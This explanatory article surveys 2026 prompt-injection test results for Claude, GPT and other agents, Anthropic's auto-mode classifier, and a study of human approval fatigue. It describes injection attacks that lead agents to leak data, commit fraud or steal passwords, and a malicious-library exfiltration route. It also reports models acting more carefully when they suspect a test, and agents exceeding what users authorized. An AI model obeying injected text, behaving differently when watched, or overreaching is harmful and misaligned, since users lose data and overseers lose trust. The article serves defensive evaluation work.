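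Safeguards made a bigger difference in Anthropic's browser extension. The company tested it with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0 percent of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. These rates can't be compared with the 57.1 percent for Opus 4.6, which is the chance that at least one of 200 attacks succeeds.

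The card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compares models from different suppliers, again on a Gray Swan test. Schneier (2026) quotes most of the figures below in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*; the Opus 4.8 figure is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 percent |
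| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 percent |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9 percent |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, which is higher than the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on Opus 5 would succeed. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Security expert Schneier, who has long written about prompt injection, concluded that preventing it is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

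OpenAI's own results for the same models look different. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarizes the injection tests that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 card in August 2026. Direct attacks written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained, worked on Sol about 0.05 percent of the time. Indirect attacks worked 3.77 percent of the time on Sol, 3.32 percent on Terra and 2.94 percent on Luna. So Luna was the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's test and the least resistant in Gray Swan's. This disagreement is a reason not to read much into small differences between models on any one test.

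Google has published much less. VentureBeat compared the four companies' safety documents after Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 appeared in May 2026, and found injection tests for four uses of the Claude model, one use of GPT-5.5 and none of Google's Gemini 3 models. Google may well run such tests privately, but outsiders can't use its documents for those models to compare Gemini's resistance with Claude's.

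Newer Claude models have not clearly become better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. It also warns that the model is in some respects more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

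Another problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it may resist attacks better in an artificial mailbox than in a real one.

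Nearly all these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Gray Swan is only a partial exception, because it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories. Its staff wrote the paper on a later competition, which covered only indirect injection, with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). On 1 December 2026, the company launched a public tracker that includes an indirect injection benchmark. It promises to pay for these public tests itself, keep control of the findings and publish the results (Gray Swan, 2026). That should make suppliers' claims easier to check.

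### Why Anthropic stopped asking for approval

A permission check can stop an attack even when the model follows the injected instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the programmer by default before it ran a command. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these requests with auto mode, a feature that uses a classifier instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

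Users had been approving 97 percent of the requests. Most of the commands were surely harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude showed users a plan for a whole piece of work, they rejected 39 percent, which suggests that they read plans but approved commands without much attention. About half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have to answer the same question dozens of times a day stop considering it.

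Auto mode handles an action roughly as follows:

1. When Claude reads a web page, a file or a tool's output, a detector looks for attempts to hijack it. If it finds one, the software adds a warning to Claude's context.
2. When Claude proposes a tool call, the user's own permission rules apply first, except for rules so broad that they would let any code run.
3. The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and checks whether the action fits what the user asked for. It should never approve sending code or secrets to an outsider. Before Claude uploads code, it looks up whether the destination is public or private.
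4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back the old requests for approval.

The detector and the classifier are both AI systems, so they are the type of filter Willison distrusts. Anthropic argues that they can be imperfect as long as they are better than the person they replace.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

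To compare human reviewers with auto mode, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands.

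The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both checks had applied to every command, they would have stopped 943, just six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

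The study's setting was not very realistic. The testers worked in somebody else's environment, on code they did not care about, and approving a command had no consequences for them. Programmers might look harder at a command that could erase their own work. But the users who approved 97 percent of requests were working on their own projects, and the gap in the study is so wide that a fair amount of extra care would not close it. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Auto mode evidently doesn't block everything in real use, since Gusto, a payroll software company that has adopted it, sees a denial in about 10 percent of its sessions.

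The study is very informative about human supervision, which Meta's Agents Rule of Two accepts as a way to run an agent with all three risky properties. A design that depends on a person reading each request has very little protection if that person refuses only one dangerous command in seven. The study doesn't directly address prompt injection, because the researchers wrote the dangerous command into the request and nobody tried to disguise it from the classifier.

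Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The difference may not be due to the mode, because users chose their own and may have given different kinds of work to each.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks trying to get artificial attacks past the classifier by inserting them into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the earlier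 version had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

### No success in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see in advance, and ran each one ten times. In each scenario, an outsider uses text to try to make the agent leak sensitive data, commit fraud or steal a password. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 5.83 percent of attempts with a similar automatic reviewer and in 19.03 percent with full access and no reviewer.

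Trajectory Labs gave both agents its own browser tools, so the test left out protections built into the suppliers' browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published, and Anthropic notes that this could change the result.

The same article reports that attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average with auto mode and all other permission checks off. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted almost every attack on their own, leaving auto mode at most a couple to stop, so the test is good evidence that Anthropic's training works but hardly any evidence that its classifier does. The reviewer visibly helped Codex, whose model let more attacks through.

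A result of zero still leaves room for failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 0.42 percent if all 720 attempts count as independent. But each scenario was run ten times, and a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again, so repeat runs add less information than new scenarios would. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a bound of 4.1 percent. The right figure lies between these, probably nearer the higher one. An attacker who emailed 10,000 users of such an agent could expect 400 victims at 4 percent and 40 at 0.4 percent. These are the worst rates compatible with the test, and the true rate may be far lower.

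Both bounds hold only for attacks resembling the 72 in the test. Trajectory Labs optimized those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them against the newer models or auto mode. Unlike older fixed benchmarks, the test used new scenarios that Anthropic could not train on. But an adaptive attacker keeps what works instead of drawing attacks at random from a collection, so other people's failed attempts don't limit what he will find. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to raise the attack success rate against other defenses from about 1 percent to over 95 percent.

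### "Defeating the lethal trifecta"

At a conference shortly before the article appeared, Cat Wu of Anthropic's Claude Code team said that they had "pretty much mitigated every attack" in the main categories of risk and that almost everybody at Anthropic used auto mode. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar showed similar confidence when he joked about "defeating the lethal trifecta."

Willison replied on 8 August that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He had earlier predicted that coding agents would have a disaster in 2026 comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and he said he would be glad to be wrong. He also gave a counterexample in which a programmer installs a library whose documentation lists two steps for running its tests. The first step downloads some files using a malicious program, which sends out all the data it can reach. Each step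 is a normal part of a programmer's work and fits what the user asked for, so Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would stop the attack.

Shihipar's phrase is too strong even by Anthropic's own figures, because auto mode leaves the trifecta in place and only lowers the chance that an attacker can exploit it, perhaps by a lot. Anthropic doesn't claim in the article to have eliminated the risk, and it still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

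An outside test soon supported Willison's caution. In late August, Johann Rehberger reported that by having Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, work with a downloaded archive, he could get it to run his program about 80 percent of the time in his setup. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and issued a command to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that the safe way to run such an agent is in a sandbox, with restricted network access and without the user's passwords and keys.

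Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* notes that the 80 percent figure comes from a small sample and that Collab365 had not independently confirmed it. Three days after his first comment, Willison accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, since Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker. It did its job in an environment the attacker had prepared, much as in the SneakPeek case. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't refute Trajectory Labs' figure of zero, which concerned injected instructions. But it does count against the idea that auto mode has dealt with the trifecta, because a program running on the user's machine can steal data whether or not the model followed an attacker's instructions.

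The classifier did much worse in an earlier outside test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave Claude Code tasks in 128 versions that varied in risk, in how much the work could affect, and in other ways. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, or 81 percent, and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones. This test had no attacker either, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since. But the gap between 81 percent missed here and 11 percent in Anthropic's study is too large for the model version alone to explain. Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command, whereas the agent in the outside test went somewhat too far while doing reasonable work. Overreach of that kind is harder to recognize, and an attacker would rather make harmful actions look like this.

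In December 2026 ReLeak gave a reminder from another product: Microsoft's classifier and Copilot's refusals both failed against text that sounded like office business.

### Lower rates and wider permissions

The loss that users can expect from injection is roughly

attempts × success rate × damage per success

On the same Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5 in about two months. This large improvement would leave users no better off if they also let the agent do work in which a successful attack does three times as much damage. A programmer could easily increase the damage that much by giving the agent the password to a live database instead of a test copy.

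Whether auto mode widens permissions depends on what the user did before. It restricts programmers who had switched off every check, which is probably good. For those who clicked "approve" on everything, it replaces a check that had stopped working. Users who read each command lose that review, but the tester study suggests there are few of them, and they can switch back.

Anthropic recommends auto mode because it makes it practical to leave a model running for hours on large tasks. Among the company's business customers, programmers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its apps, not just the coding agent. Claude will therefore read more text from strangers, with more tools and nobody watching, which gives attackers more attempts.

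Better models and checks have probably more than made up for this where the threat is an accident or a crude attack left on a web page for any agent to find. Such attacks don't adapt, and the best models of 2026 resist nearly all of them. Users of weaker models can't assume the same, as the 43.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna shows.

The falling success rates don't justify wider access when a patient attacker is targeting a particular victim. Nobody has published a test in which skilled people attacked auto mode for weeks with full knowledge of how it works and failed. Until someone does, the success rate in that formula is unknown for the attacker who matters most, but the user can still control the damage. An agent that reads customers' messages can do most of its work without the keys to the live system. When it does need them, a person can approve one plan for the whole job instead of approving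 every command. Anthropic's users seem to read such plans, but they don't read each command when there are hundreds.
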